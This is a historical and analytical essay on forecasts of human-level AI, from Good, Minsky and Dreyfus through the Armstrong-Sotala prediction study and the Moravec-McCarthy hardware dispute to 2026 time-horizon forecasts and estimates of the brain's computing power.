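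Good's prediction rested on both software understanding and hardware growth. He thought someone first had to discover how to make a lizard's mind, and that most of the remaining progress would then come from a bigger machine. He called 1978 a guess and offered no calculation for it.

### The quotation in *Life*

The most extreme forecast of the period is probably not genuine. In November 1970 the journalist Brad Darrach published an article in *Life* magazine about Shakey, a robot at Stanford. He quoted Minsky as saying that in three to eight years a machine would have the general intelligence of an average person, and that within months of that it would reach the level of a genius.

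Minsky vehemently denied having said this and wrote a long rebuttal. In a later interview he called the quotation "made up". Muehlhauser gives several reasons to believe him. Bert Raphael, who worked on the robot Shakey, said Darrach had described demonstrations that never took place and had invented other quotations. Darrach wrote that Shakey could travel around the moon for months without instructions from Earth, but it could barely get down a straight corridor. He also misspelled the robot's name and called Alan Turing "Ronald".

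Minsky's own expectations in 1970 are harder to establish. He later said that he had agreed with McCarthy's estimate of four to four hundred years, but the earliest record Muehlhauser found of Minsky endorsing it dates from 1981. Darrach also reported that other researchers preferred an estimate of fifteen years to one of eight, and that most of the sceptics he met were computer hardware engineers. The sceptics' profession would fit the view that the optimists neglected hardware, but the report of it comes from the same unreliable article.

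### What other computer scientists expected

The famous forecasts came from a few people, and most early publications on AI gave no date. Researchers with modest expectations may have had less reason to announce them. In 1960 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider reported an Air Force study group's estimate that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking on their own until 1980. He wanted to spend the intervening years, which he said might number 10 or 500, on programs that helped people think.

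The first known survey dates from 1972. The British researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists, who worked in machine intelligence or close to it, when computers would show intelligence at the adult human level. Of these, 27% said within 20 years, 32% said in 20 to 50 years, and 42% said later than that. (The figures add to 101% because of rounding.)

About three quarters of these scientists therefore rejected the kind of date that Simon and Minsky had made famous. The 27% who gave the earliest answer were wrong, since no human-level machine existed by 1992. The next 32% predicted one by 2022, when there was still no general agreement that one existed. Michie's respondents do not seem to have given their confidence in these answers. The survey also took place after a decade of disappointments, so it cannot show what the same people would have said in 1960.

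### Dreyfus and the first-step fallacy

Dreyfus attacked the early forecasts before most of their deadlines had passed. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published his critique, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965), in December 1965. It started with Simon's 1957 predictions, whose deadline was still two years away.

Hubert Dreyfus found little progress. A leading scientist had praised a program by Herbert Gelernter for discovering a geometry proof that the greatest mathematicians had missed for 2,000 years. But the theorem, that an isosceles triangle has two equal angles, is one of the first in any geometry textbook, and Pappus had published the same proof around the year 300. Simon and Newell's chess program had lost to a ten-year-old beginner in 35 moves in October 1960. Forecasts with shorter deadlines had already failed. Gelernter wrote in 1960 that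 few experts would dispute that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory three years later. In 1957 another researcher promised that a device that could read a whole printed page at a glance would be ready within about two years.

In nearly every part of the field, Dreyfus saw early success on simple tasks followed by bold claims and then stalled progress. Machine translation was the clearest case. Researchers quickly built automatic dictionaries that replaced words one by one, and over the next ten years five government agencies spent about $16 million on the subject. But no program could reliably choose the right meaning of a word from its context.

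The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who had worked on translation, called the underlying error the first-step fallacy, which is treating success with a simple system as the first step towards an intelligent one. Dreyfus compared it to climbing a tree and claiming "tangible progress" towards the moon.

Early progress on a search problem, such as choosing moves in chess, can make the remaining work look smaller than it is. If each further step multiplies the work by ten, a program that solves a problem four steps deep is far less than a fifth of the way to solving one twenty steps deep. A computer a million times as fast would take it only six steps further in the same time. If speed doubles every two years, that computer is forty years away, so hardware growth alone would not soon get the program to twenty steps.

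Dreyfus thought that people avoid this explosion because they do not search in the same way. He described three abilities that he believed programs lacked:

- **Fringe consciousness.** A chess player notices that an opponent's rook is undefended without checking every piece in turn, because vague awareness of the whole board draws attention to the promising area. Only then does the player start counting out moves.
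- **Telling the essential from the accidental.** Someone with insight into a problem sees its basic structure and ignores details that do not matter. Newell and Simon's problem-solving program needed its programmers to sort its operations into essential and inessential ones.
- **Tolerance of ambiguity.** People understand a sentence with several possible meanings because the context narrows it down sufficiently, without listing every reading.

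He concluded that programs could not acquire these abilities, and that major progress would require "computers of an entirely different sort", of which the human brain was the only known example. He thought the obstacle was the kind of hardware rather than its speed, so even a digital computer a million times as fast would not overcome it.

AI researchers were scathing about Dreyfus. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Papert (1968) mocked him for arguing that a computer could not move a mechanical arm fast enough to play ping-pong. A draft of the work has a chapter headed "Liars?", in which Papert asks whether Simon had really hidden his own difficulties.

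Later reviewers have judged Dreyfus's critique more favorably. Muehlhauser found it largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons. Armstrong and colleagues also call it prescient, particularly about ambiguity, but think that Dreyfus went too far. By 2014 ordinary digital computers could beat any human at chess, translate most passages understandably and win the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, whose clues depend on wordplay. Deep Blue had won at chess largely by counting out moves, a method Dreyfus considered hopeless for the full game.

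Dreyfus's conclusion about digital computers was false if taken literally. Muehlhauser reads him as often meaning a digital computer programmed with the techniques of the 1960s, and on that reading he was mostly right. His argument is then about software understanding, because a new method on the same kind of machine could supply the missing abilities. Dreyfus traced the stagnation to how the programs worked, which offers an alternative to the view that weak hardware caused the early failures.

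### Forecasts and expert systems after 1973

By the mid-1970s most researchers had become cautious. Muehlhauser found only three forecasts of human-level AI, or something like it, made by individuals between 1971 and 1992 in a collection of published forecasts. Moravec made two of them, and the computer scientist David Waltz made the third. All three extrapolated the growth of computing power to when it would match an estimate of the brain's.

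Forecasters in these two decades did take hardware into account, contrary to the charge that they ignored it. The sample is only three forecasts, and Muehlhauser came across several others that the collection had missed, but the three show that people were already using the hardware argument to set dates by the 1970s. Moravec suggested in 1976 that machines might equal people within a decade, and he was as plainly wrong as Simon had been.

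The excitement of the early 1980s came from expert systems, programs that apply the decision rules of human specialists to one narrow task. The first commercial success, R1, worked out the components needed for customers' computer orders at the Digital Equipment Corporation. By 1986 it was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. The chemical company DuPont had 100 expert systems in use by 1988 and 500 in development. Over the same period, the AI industry grew from a few million dollars a year to billions.

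In 1981 the Japanese government announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers. American companies responded with a research consortium, and Britain restored funding it had cut in the 1970s. These programmes included chip design as well as AI.

Some of this publicity suggested human-level machines. A 1982 article in *Fortune* opened with the question of whether researchers were close to a breakthrough to genuine intelligence, but then described how hard it was to get even simple programs to work. Muehlhauser concluded that most of the enthusiasm was for narrow, profitable systems. Its collapse is therefore poor evidence about forecasts of strong AI, which few people made in the 1980s.

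In 1984, Minsky and Schank argued that the expert systems behind the boom mostly used twenty-year-old programming techniques. In their view, cheaper computing had made these techniques practical but not more intelligent, and real advances would need breakthroughs in programming.

Researchers also knew that the need for funding encouraged exaggeration. Patrick Winston of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology recalled that when funding was scarce, the field had been "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration". At a panel in 1984, senior scientists warned that inflated expectations could bring on an "AI winter", a collapse in funding and interest. The forecasts of the 1960s may reflect this pressure as well as what the forecasters believed, though nobody can measure how much.

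### The study of 95 predictions

The best-known statistical claim about AI forecasts is that they always put strong AI about twenty years away. Armstrong and Sotala tested it on a database of 257 predictions made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, taking the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range. He did not adjust the dates of forecasters who had predicted machines slightly below the human level or far above it.

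Forecasts of 15 to 25 years ahead were the most common. Among forecasters the study classed as experts, 21 of 62 predictions (34%) were for 16 to 25 years ahead, as were 13 of 33 (39%) among the others. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. The study found no support for a rival theory that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of the 55 predictions that could test this theory fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

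Good's forecasts fit the 20-year pattern well. His predicted date was 20 years away in 1959, 16 in 1962 and 24 in 1970. In the 8 years between the last two forecasts, he postponed the date by 16 years.

It can be rational to keep predicting that strong AI is the same number of years away. If its chance of arriving is the same every year, at h, the median wait is always about ln 2/h years. With h at 3.5%, the right answer would have been about 20 years in both 1960 and 1990. But this reasoning doesn't apply to a forecast that extends a hardware trend towards a fixed target, because the predicted arrival should get one year closer every year. If the predicted date keeps getting later, either the trend has slowed or the forecaster has changed the target.

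The study's most striking finding was that experts and non-experts made nearly identical forecasts. AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, later traced this to a mistake with a spreadsheet. The data had no column for whether a forecaster was an expert, but it had one for how the person had reached the prediction. One possible entry was "expert authority", which meant roughly that the forecast relied on an expert's unexplained judgement. Exactly 62 predictions had this label, the same as the number of supposed experts, and Sotala agreed that the label had probably been mistaken for a record of who was an expert.

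The error put some people in both groups. Good, Moravec and Kurzweil each counted as an expert when they relied on their own judgement and as a non-expert when they gave a calculation. Darrach, the *Life* journalist, counted as an expert. The 2014 paper by Armstrong and colleagues repeats the faulty comparison.

Armstrong then regrouped the forecasts by type of forecaster. "AGI researchers" here means people who work specifically on general intelligence.

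| Forecasters | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---:|---:|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups differ considerably. People who worked on general intelligence were the most optimistic, perhaps because optimists choose that work. Armstrong still saw a preference for predictions of 10 to 25 years in every group except the last, but he called the data "incredibly sparse".

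The sample is also biased. Muehlhauser sorted an edited version of the collection, with 65 forecasts, by source. Five came from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close-knit circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and 23 from a single series of interviews in 2011 and 2012, together about 70% of the total. The compilers had links to the futurists and to the website that published most of the interviews, so a search by people from another field might have produced a different pattern. People who thought that nobody could give a date would not appear in the collection.

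Armstrong and Sotala's objection to hardware forecasts rests on a distinction between "grind", which is progress that comes from steady work and money, and "insight", which requires a new idea. People can predict grind fairly well, and Moore's law is a good example. Nobody knows how to predict insight, which is why mathematicians rarely say when someone will solve a famous problem. A forecaster who argues that AI will arrive when computers reach a certain speed is treating it as grind, and must show that no further insight is necessary. Armstrong and Sotala found that forecasters often left this step out.

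### Where forecasts stand in 2026

Some of the most closely watched forecasts now start from measurements of what AI systems can do. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes successfully half the time, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) found that this horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months since 2019. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), by Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead of the forecasting group AI Futures, put the doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months.

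The projected date depends heavily on the doubling time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) gave the best model a horizon of at least 16 hours, near the limit of what its tasks can measure. A working year is about 2,000 hours, or 125 times as long, which takes seven doublings. Counting from that model's evaluation in March 2026, the horizon would reach a working year in mid-2028 if it doubled every four months, and in spring 2030 if it doubled every seven.

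A forecaster using this method does not have to choose between hardware and software, since a time horizon reflects faster chips, better methods and larger budgets together. The forecaster must still assume that whatever caused past growth will continue. The method also risks the first-step fallacy, because success at tasks that testers can set and score may not extend to everything else people do.

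Other forecasts combine the judgements of many people, who may have different reasons for them. In July 2026, the public forecasting site Metaculus listed August 2028 for "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for the first general AI system. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming AGI arrives by then, the experts' median date was 2050, and the median for superforecasters, people with excellent records at prediction, was 2047.

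The institute's dates are again 21 to 24 years away, though it has reported that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Part of the gap between 2032 and 2050 comes from the definition. The institute asked its panel about a machine that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, so a single occupation in which machines still fell short would delay the date.

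## The dispute over whether early computers were too weak

The early forecasts may have failed because computers were too slow, because nobody knew what program to run, or for both reasons. Moravec and his adviser, McCarthy, argued about this in May 1976, in two documents they wrote at Stanford seventeen days apart.

### Moravec's case for raw power

Moravec (1976), in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, blamed much of AI's disappointing progress on a shortage of computing power. He worked on computer vision using a PDP-10, then the standard machine in AI laboratories. He estimated that matching human vision would take 100,000 of these computers, and matching the whole nervous system about a million.

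Moravec thought the shortage of computing power made researchers waste their effort. He believed most AI problems had "known brute force solutions", which replace ingenuity with massive calculation, but existing machines ran them too slowly. Researchers therefore looked for methods that needed less computation, even where they had no evidence that any existed. Moravec compared this to designing the perfect aeroplane from first principles, whereas with a powerful enough engine, people could get a bad aeroplane into the air and improve it from experience.

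Faster computers would also let researchers without a good theory run rival schemes and compare the results. They would save programmers' time, too, by making slower but more convenient languages practical. A program in Lisp, a language popular in AI, was easier to write than hand-tuned machine code but could run 10 to 100 times slower, which would not matter on a fast enough machine. Moravec expected this approach to produce systems as efficient as any that came from theory, and to produce them sooner.

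He also thought the power would soon be affordable. The price of electronics had fallen tenfold every five years since 1950. He expected it to fall a hundredfold in the next five years, as manufacturers put microprocessors into consumer products, and another tenfold in the five years after that. In 1976, $1,000 bought the parts for a computer somewhat less powerful than a PDP-10. A million dollars therefore bought about a thousand of them, and he predicted it would buy the equivalent of a million in ten years.

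This forecast was far too optimistic. It implied that the computing power of a PDP-10 would cost about a dollar in 1986, but Moravec (2004) recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that it still cost tens of thousands of dollars in the mid-1980s. That price, however, was for a complete workstation and not just its main parts.

### McCarthy's reply and the overnight test

McCarthy shared Moravec's general optimism but doubted his conclusions. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), he wrote that the ideas of the time might not produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the computing power, a thousand times more than Moravec had asked for. He also thought existing computers could reach human-level intelligence, and perhaps human-level vision, if people programmed them well enough. But he conceded that the shortest path to AI might well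 include Moravec's million-fold increase.

This concession brought the two men's positions closer, since Moravec had argued that raw power was the quickest route but not the only one. They still disagreed about brute force. McCarthy called the claim that most AI problems had known brute-force solutions "simply false".

McCarthy backed this up with Moravec's own figures. A PDP-10 took 160 seconds to apply one simple operation, such as filtering out a local average, to a picture of a million points. Moravec assumed that human vision applies about a thousand such operations to each picture. The computer could therefore process a picture fully in 160,000 seconds, or just under two days, and McCarthy pointed out that Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. The newer KL-10, which was five times as fast, would need about nine hours, so anyone who had a brute-force solution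 to vision could demonstrate it overnight.

The same reasoning applies to other abilities. A computer that is a million times too slow needs about 12 days to do what a brain does in one second. That is too slow to control a robot, but fast enough to show that a program works. If researchers had lacked only speed, they should have been able to write programs that gave the right answers very slowly.

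McCarthy's test has limits. The PDP-10 had about 9.4 million bits of memory, and a picture of a million points at 8 bits each would fill most of it. More importantly, finding a solution takes much more computing than demonstrating one. Trying a thousand candidate programs on a single picture would take about five years on a PDP-10, but less than three minutes on a machine a million times as fast. This supports Moravec's argument that researchers with more computing power could learn by experiment.

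The test also depends on how large the shortfall was. In 1997 Bostrom put the minimum speed for human-like performance at about 100 million times that of the AI computers of the 1970s. If he was right, those computers would have needed more than three years to match one second of brain activity, so running a program overnight could not have demonstrated human-like performance.

### "You want the Einsteins first"

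In 1977 McCarthy told a journalist that AI required "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", the American wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. According to the article, which Muehlhauser found, he added that "you want the Einsteins first". McCarthy meant that conceptual breakthroughs had to come before a large engineering effort, and he already estimated that AI would take five to 500 years. Moravec later remembered the joke as two Newtons and three Einsteins.

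In 2004 Moravec recalled imagining an engineering project on the scale of the Apollo moon programme, which would connect a million microprocessors in about ten years for a few billion dollars. Researchers would then develop their algorithms on the machine as it grew.

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had discussed both requirements at the 1961 panel where Minsky spoke about the IBM 704. Shannon said that a computer with enough memory could in principle imitate the brain exactly, if the brain is a machine. He added that it might do so very slowly, and that someone would first have to describe the brain in full detail. He considered the lack of such a description the more important obstacle. In 1963 he wrote that even with ten billion circuit elements, roughly his figure for the neurons in a brain, nobody would know how to connect them.

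Moravec offered a less flattering explanation for his colleagues' lack of interest in computing power. He wrote in 1978 that many people in AI's early days suspected their machines were much too small, but hoped that clever mathematics and better computers would soon make up the difference. Later, the idea that the gap might still be enormous was "swept under the rug". He blamed wishful thinking and a fear that AI would look impractical and lose its funding. This may be true of some researchers, but it is a poor explanation of McCarthy's view, because someone worried about funding was unlikely to tell the press, as he did, that success might take 500 years.

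### The plateau at 1 MIPS

Anyone who makes the hardware argument has to explain why AI progressed so slowly between the 1960s and the 1980s, when computers were improving enormously. Moravec answered that AI researchers did not get faster computers during those years.

The speed of a research computer equals the computing power that a dollar buys, multiplied by the number of dollars spent on the machine. Computing power per dollar rose rapidly. But the money available for each machine fell just as fast, so the two changes cancelled out and speeds stayed near 1 MIPS. Bostrom quotes the figures that Moravec gave in 1997:

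| Period | Typical price of an AI research machine | Approximate speed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Mid-1960s | $10,000,000 | 1 MIPS |
| 1970s | $1,000,000 | 1 MIPS |
| Early 1980s | $100,000 | 1 MIPS |
| Late 1980s | $10,000 | 1 MIPS |
| 1993 | A few thousand dollars | 10 MIPS |
| 1995 | A few thousand dollars | 30 MIPS |
| 1997 | A few thousand dollars | Over 100 MIPS |

In the 1960s, generous American defence spending after the launch of Sputnik paid for supercomputers. Funding declined after the Vietnam War, and researchers moved to cheaper machines. By the 1990s many of them used personal computers and had little room for further savings, so better chips now gave them faster machines. The speed of these machines rose tenfold between 1993 and 1997. Moravec observed that machines were suddenly reading text, recognising speech and driving across the country.

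If this account is right, the decades of slow progress are little evidence of what faster computers can do, because AI researchers had hardly used any. The account also helps explain why Moravec's dates kept moving. By the end of the 1970s he no longer expected an Apollo-sized project, but he thought an effort like that of the nuclear weapons laboratories could provide the necessary computing power in about twenty years. In the mid-1980s he gave up on that too, and calculated that a $10,000 computer would be fast enough in 2020 or 2030. Smaller budgets explain part of the delay, but he had also raised his estimate of the brain's speed.

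The plateau was less flat than the round figures suggest. The KL-10 was already five times as fast as the older PDP-10 that Moravec had used for his estimates. Many people also shared each large computer at once, and Moravec estimated in 1976 that each user got about a tenth of a PDP-10. A researcher who moved from a shared million-dollar machine to a workstation of the same speed could therefore get ten times the computing power, although the table shows no change.

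Faster machines also existed throughout this period. In 1978 Moravec estimated that the largest scientific computers were about 100 times as fast as a PDP-10. Chess programmers used such machines. In March 1977 a program from Northwestern University won the Minnesota Open on a computer about 20 times as fast as those earlier chess programs had used. But chess has a known brute-force method, and McCarthy denied that most AI problems had one.

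The successes of the 1990s do not settle the dispute, because methods were changing while computers were getting faster. Bostrom noted a new optimism at the time among researchers working on neural networks and genetic algorithms. To find out how much methods and speed each contributed, someone would have to run old programs on new machines or new programs on old ones, as people later did with chess.

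### Bostrom's argument from past failure

Bostrom used the plateau to argue that AI's past failure is no evidence against its future success. He wrote that AI could not possibly have succeeded in the 1970s, because the computers of the time were about as powerful as an insect's brain, and that they achieved roughly insect-level intelligence. He argued that the cause of the failure would be gone once computers matched the human brain in power.

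Part of this argument is sound. If strong AI requires both fast enough hardware and good enough methods, researchers whose hardware is too slow will fail whether their methods are good or bad. Their failure therefore provides no evidence about the methods.

But weak hardware may not have been the only cause of the failure. If the methods of the time were also inadequate, faster computers alone would not have prevented it. McCarthy doubted that those methods would have worked even on stronger machines.

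Bostrom expected better software to come from studying how the brain learns, and guessed that neuroscientists would know enough by about 2012. He had little faith in older programs like CYC, whose developers had spent more than a decade entering facts and rules by hand. His conclusion is therefore reasonable if it means that the failure of old methods does not rule out new ones, but that would be true even if the old computers had been fast enough.

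The machines' abilities were also more uneven than the comparison with insects suggests. By 1978 a program from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology could do algebra and calculus better, in many ways, than most people experienced in them. Programs did worst at seeing, hearing and common sense. Moravec argued that people have special wiring for such tasks, so a computer needs far more power to compete with them. But a lack of software understanding would also explain this pattern, since people know the rules of algebra and cannot say how they recognise a face.

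The two explanations make different predictions only once the hardware is fast enough. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that current methods are adequate, and that adequate methods on fast enough hardware would succeed within ten years with a probability of 80%. If ten years pass without success, the probability that the methods are adequate falls to

(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1) = 1/6,

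or about 17%. Ten years of failure on hopelessly slow machines would have left it at 50%. Bostrom's argument therefore protects AI from the evidence of its early failures, but it stops working when the hardware arrives. In postscripts from 2005 and 2008, he reported that the fastest supercomputer had passed his lower estimate of the brain's power, and that no major breakthrough in general AI seemed to have occurred. He had, however, allowed up to another decade for AI researchers to get machines that fast.

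### Lanier on slow and brittle software

The argument about software resumed with *One Half a Manifesto*, in which the virtual reality pioneer Jaron Lanier (2000) attacked the belief that Moore's law would improve every aspect of computing. He accepted that hardware was improving exponentially, and thought it reasonable to wonder whether a computer a million times as fast as his own could do whatever a brain does. But he complained that programmers did not seem to write much better software as computers got faster. He described a "reverse Moore's Law", in which programs became slower and more bloated until they used up all the available speed and memory.

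His example was a program that indexed the files on his laptop for searching. Around 1990 this took an hour. Ten years later, on a far faster laptop, he had to leave it running overnight.

Part of the reason is mathematical. Suppose a program's work grows as n^k, where n is the amount of data, and the data and the computer's speed both increase by a factor of g. The running time changes by a factor of g^k/g, or g^(k−1). It stays the same if k is 1, but if k is 2, a hundredfold increase in both data and speed makes the program take a hundred times as long. Different parts of a computer also improve at different rates. In Lanier's example, hard disk capacity had grown faster than the speed at which the computer could read the disks.

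Lanier's other explanation was brittleness. "Software breaks before it bends," he wrote, meaning that a small error can stop a whole program. As programs grow, they accumulate old code, and programmers spend increasing effort making the pieces work together. Competition to release new versions quickly leaves little time to plan ahead. Lanier saw no evidence that hardware would improve fast enough to overcome these problems without new intellectual achievements. He doubted that software would evolve by itself. More than a decade of work on programs that improve by imitating natural selection had produced some impressive isolated results, but nothing that made software better in general.

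Most of his evidence came from everyday software, so it bears only indirectly on strong AI. A badly written word processor does not show that nobody can find a design for intelligence. He admitted he was being a little unfair, since speech recognition and translation had improved. His more relevant claim, in *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil* (2000), was that faster computers do not imply that computer science is improving exponentially too. This separates hardware from software understanding, as McCarthy had.

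### Kurzweil's reply

In *One Half of an Argument*, Kurzweil (2001) agreed that powerful hardware was "a necessary but not sufficient condition" for human-level machines. But he thought software was also improving exponentially, only more slowly. He estimated that the productivity of software development doubled about every six years, while the computing power a dollar could buy doubled about every year.

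This estimate came from his own forty years of developing software. His teams of three or four people finished projects in a few months. Similar work had taken a dozen or more people at least a year 25 years before. If "a few months" means three, the work fell from at least 144 person-months to between 9 and 12, making the teams at least 12 to 16 times as productive. Doubling every six years for 25 years gives a factor of 18, which is consistent with his figures, but the figures are based on only one man's experience.

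Kurzweil also compared speech recognition programs. In 1985, a $5,000 program recognized 1,000 words and required pauses between them. In 2001, a $50 program recognized 100,000 words and handled continuous speech. The number of words per dollar had risen ten-thousandfold. But at the rate Kurzweil gave for programmers' productivity growth, their productivity would have risen only about sixfold in those 16 years. Most of the improvement must therefore have come from other sources, including faster computers, better methods and a larger market.

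Productivity measures how quickly people can write a program once they know what it should do, so it is also the wrong measure of software understanding. Kurzweil accused Lanier of "engineer's pessimism" and compared him to the biochemists who doubted in 1985 that anyone could read the human genome within 15 years. They had just spent a year reading one ten-thousandth of it, but if the yearly output doubles every year, the whole genome takes a little over 13 years. The biochemists, however, already had a method that worked and needed to make it faster. In Armstrong and Sotala's terms, reading the genome was "grind", while McCarthy thought that AI still required "insight".

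Kurzweil's answer to this problem was that researchers could discover the methods of human intelligence by studying the brain region by region, and then combine those methods with others. As evidence, he pointed to Lloyd Watts, who had built software models of more than a dozen regions involved in hearing. When engineers used these models to prepare sound for a speech recognition program, the program could pick out one speaker against background noise. This shows that copying part of the brain can improve a program, though hearing is only a small part of intelligence.

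He did not think that brain-like software had to be brittle. His own field, pattern recognition, used neural networks and other self-organising methods, which can develop complex behaviour that nobody has written out in advance. He thought the brain worked in the same way. Its design, he believed, took up only 23 million bytes of the genome, less than Microsoft Word, and started with partly random connections that then organised themselves through experience. AlphaZero later supported his point about self-organising methods, though it did not copy a brain.

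### Predictions that people could check

Lanier predicted that if Moore's law held for another twenty or thirty years while software stayed mediocre, almost everyone alive would be busy maintaining computers. He called this "a planet of helpdesks". Nothing close to it had happened by 2026. He also thought a computer a million times as fast as his might be a cheap consumer product by about 2030. Doubling speed every eighteen months for thirty years would give that increase.

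He was certain that a program would win the annual Turing test prize within the coming years, but he did not expect this to settle anything, because people might mistake the machine for a person after lowering their own standards to suit it. The prediction is therefore a poor test of his disagreement with Kurzweil, who could read the same result as a success for AI.

Kurzweil's six-year doubling time implies a sixteenfold rise in productivity between 2001 and 2025. A job that took four programmers four months in 2001 should have taken one programmer one month by 2025. This is hard to check across the industry because there is no agreed unit of software output. Counting lines of code would treat the bloat Lanier complained about as productivity. Kurzweil's forecast for neuroscience is easier to test. He called it conservative to expect detailed models of the brain's several hundred regions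 within thirty years, or by 2031.

He made a more precise prediction about hardware. According to a critic's letter in the magazine Commentary, he expected $1,000 to buy a brain's worth of computing in 2020. The critic objected that nobody had any idea how to build such a thing at any price. But the prediction is about computing power, so whether it came true depends on how much computing power a brain has.

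## Estimates of the brain's computing power and what happened when machines reached them

Every date based on the hardware argument, including Kurzweil's for a $1,000 brain, requires a figure for the brain's speed. Nobody can measure this directly, because neurons do not carry out instructions one after another as a processor does. Some researchers start from a part of the brain whose job a computer program can already do, and scale up to the whole brain. Others count the signals that pass between neurons. In the late 1990s, these methods gave estimates that differed by a factor of a thousand.

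### Scaling up from the retina

In *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, Moravec (1998) started from the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Its output leaves through about a million nerve fibres. Each fibre reports on edges or movement in one small patch of the image, and the whole retina handles about ten images a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, so matching the retina takes

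10^6 detections × 10 images a second × 100 instructions = 10^9 instructions a second,

or 1,000 MIPS. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. Multiplying by that figure gives 10^14 operations a second, or 100 million MIPS.

The last step assumes that the rest of the brain does as much computing per cubic centimetre as the retina. Bostrom thought the rest of the brain probably did less useful work for its size, since evolution had presumably optimised a simple task like finding edges more thoroughly than higher thought. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith reviewed such estimates in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), written for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving. He gave little weight to the retina method. He was unsure how much computing it would take to reproduce everything the retina does,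 and some recent models of retinal neurons gave higher figures than Moravec's.

Moravec's estimate also assumes a good deal of software understanding. Dividing 10^14 instructions a second among 10^11 neurons leaves 1,000 for each. That is probably too few to simulate a neuron, which can send 1,000 precisely timed pulses a second. Moravec had in mind very efficient programs that would reproduce what groups of a thousand neurons do together. Writing them would require knowing what those groups do, and in 1998 nobody knew this for most of the brain.

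Moravec checked his estimate against chess. Programs on ordinary computers used about 16,000 instructions for each position, so Deep Blue's 200 million positions a second were equivalent to about 3 × 10^12 instructions a second, or a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. He found it plausible that Kasparov's brain was one-thirtieth efficient at chess, which would explain why he and Deep Blue were so evenly matched. But nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency. If the brain ran at 10^16 operations a second, an efficiency of 1/3,000 would explain the match equally well. The later estimate that Stockfish could have played at Deep Blue's level on a 1994 personal computer further weakens the check, because the computing power that chess requires depends so much on the program.

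### How Moravec's figure and dates moved

Moravec had been making such estimates for over twenty years, and in 2004 he described how they had changed. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky discussed an estimate from Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children* in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), a dialogue with partly imaginary speakers. The 2010 date in the table comes from this dialogue.

| When he made the estimate | Operations a second | Basis | Machine and expected date |
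|---|---:|---|---|
| 1974 | 10^12 | Switching operations in the brain | A million linked microprocessors for a few billion dollars, about 1984 |
| 1976 | About 10^12 (a million PDP-10s) | 40 billion neurons switching 1,000 times a second | A million dollars' worth of processors, about 1986 |
| Late 1970s | No new figure | | A supercomputer, about 2000 |
| Mid-1980s to 1988 | 10^13 | Retina, scaled by number of neurons | A supercomputer about 2010, a $10,000 computer in 2020 or 2030 |
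| 1998 | 10^14 | Retina, scaled by volume | A $1,000 machine in the 2020s |

In 1976 Moravec treated each neuron as a switch that is either firing or not and can change a thousand times a second. On that basis, the brain's forty billion neurons can produce up to 4 × 10^13 bits of new information a second. By the same measure, he rated a PDP-10 computer at no more than 10^7 bits a second. The ratio is about four million, which he rounded to a million.

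He later switched from neuron count to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. By his 1998 figures, the brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina but 100,000 times its volume. Scaling the retina's 10^9 operations by neuron count would therefore give 10^12, a hundredth of his estimate from volume.

This hundredfold increase explains only part of the delay in his dates. In 1974 he expected a few billion dollars, say three billion, to buy 10^12 operations a second in 1984. In 1998 he required 10^14 for $1,000, which is 300 million times as much computing per dollar. That takes 28 doublings, or 42 years at eighteen months each, which moves the date from 1984 to 2026. His forecasts of 1974 and 1998 therefore fit much the same hardware trend. Raising the estimate for the brain added about seven doublings, or ten years. The other three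 decades were added because he no longer hoped that anyone would spend billions.

His reason for waiting until the price fell to $1,000 was economic. The most powerful computers of 1998 were already within a factor of a hundred of his estimate, but they cost tens of millions of dollars. He thought nobody would devote such a machine to imitating one person when "millions of inexpensive original-model humans" were available.

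### Counting synapses

Bostrom's higher estimate came from counting the signals that cross synapses:

10^11 neurons × 5,000 synapses × 100 signals a second × 5 bits = 2.5 × 10^17 bits a second.

He treated each bit as one operation and rounded the result down to 10^17. He thought the true value could not be much higher but might be much lower. Large groups of neurons often have to fire together for a signal to stand out from background noise, and a computer would not need this repetition.

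His figure of 100 signals a second was also high. Yudkowsky notes that a typical neuron can fire at most about 200 times a second, and that most fire far more slowly at any given moment. If the average were one signal a second, the same multiplication would give 2.5 × 10^15.

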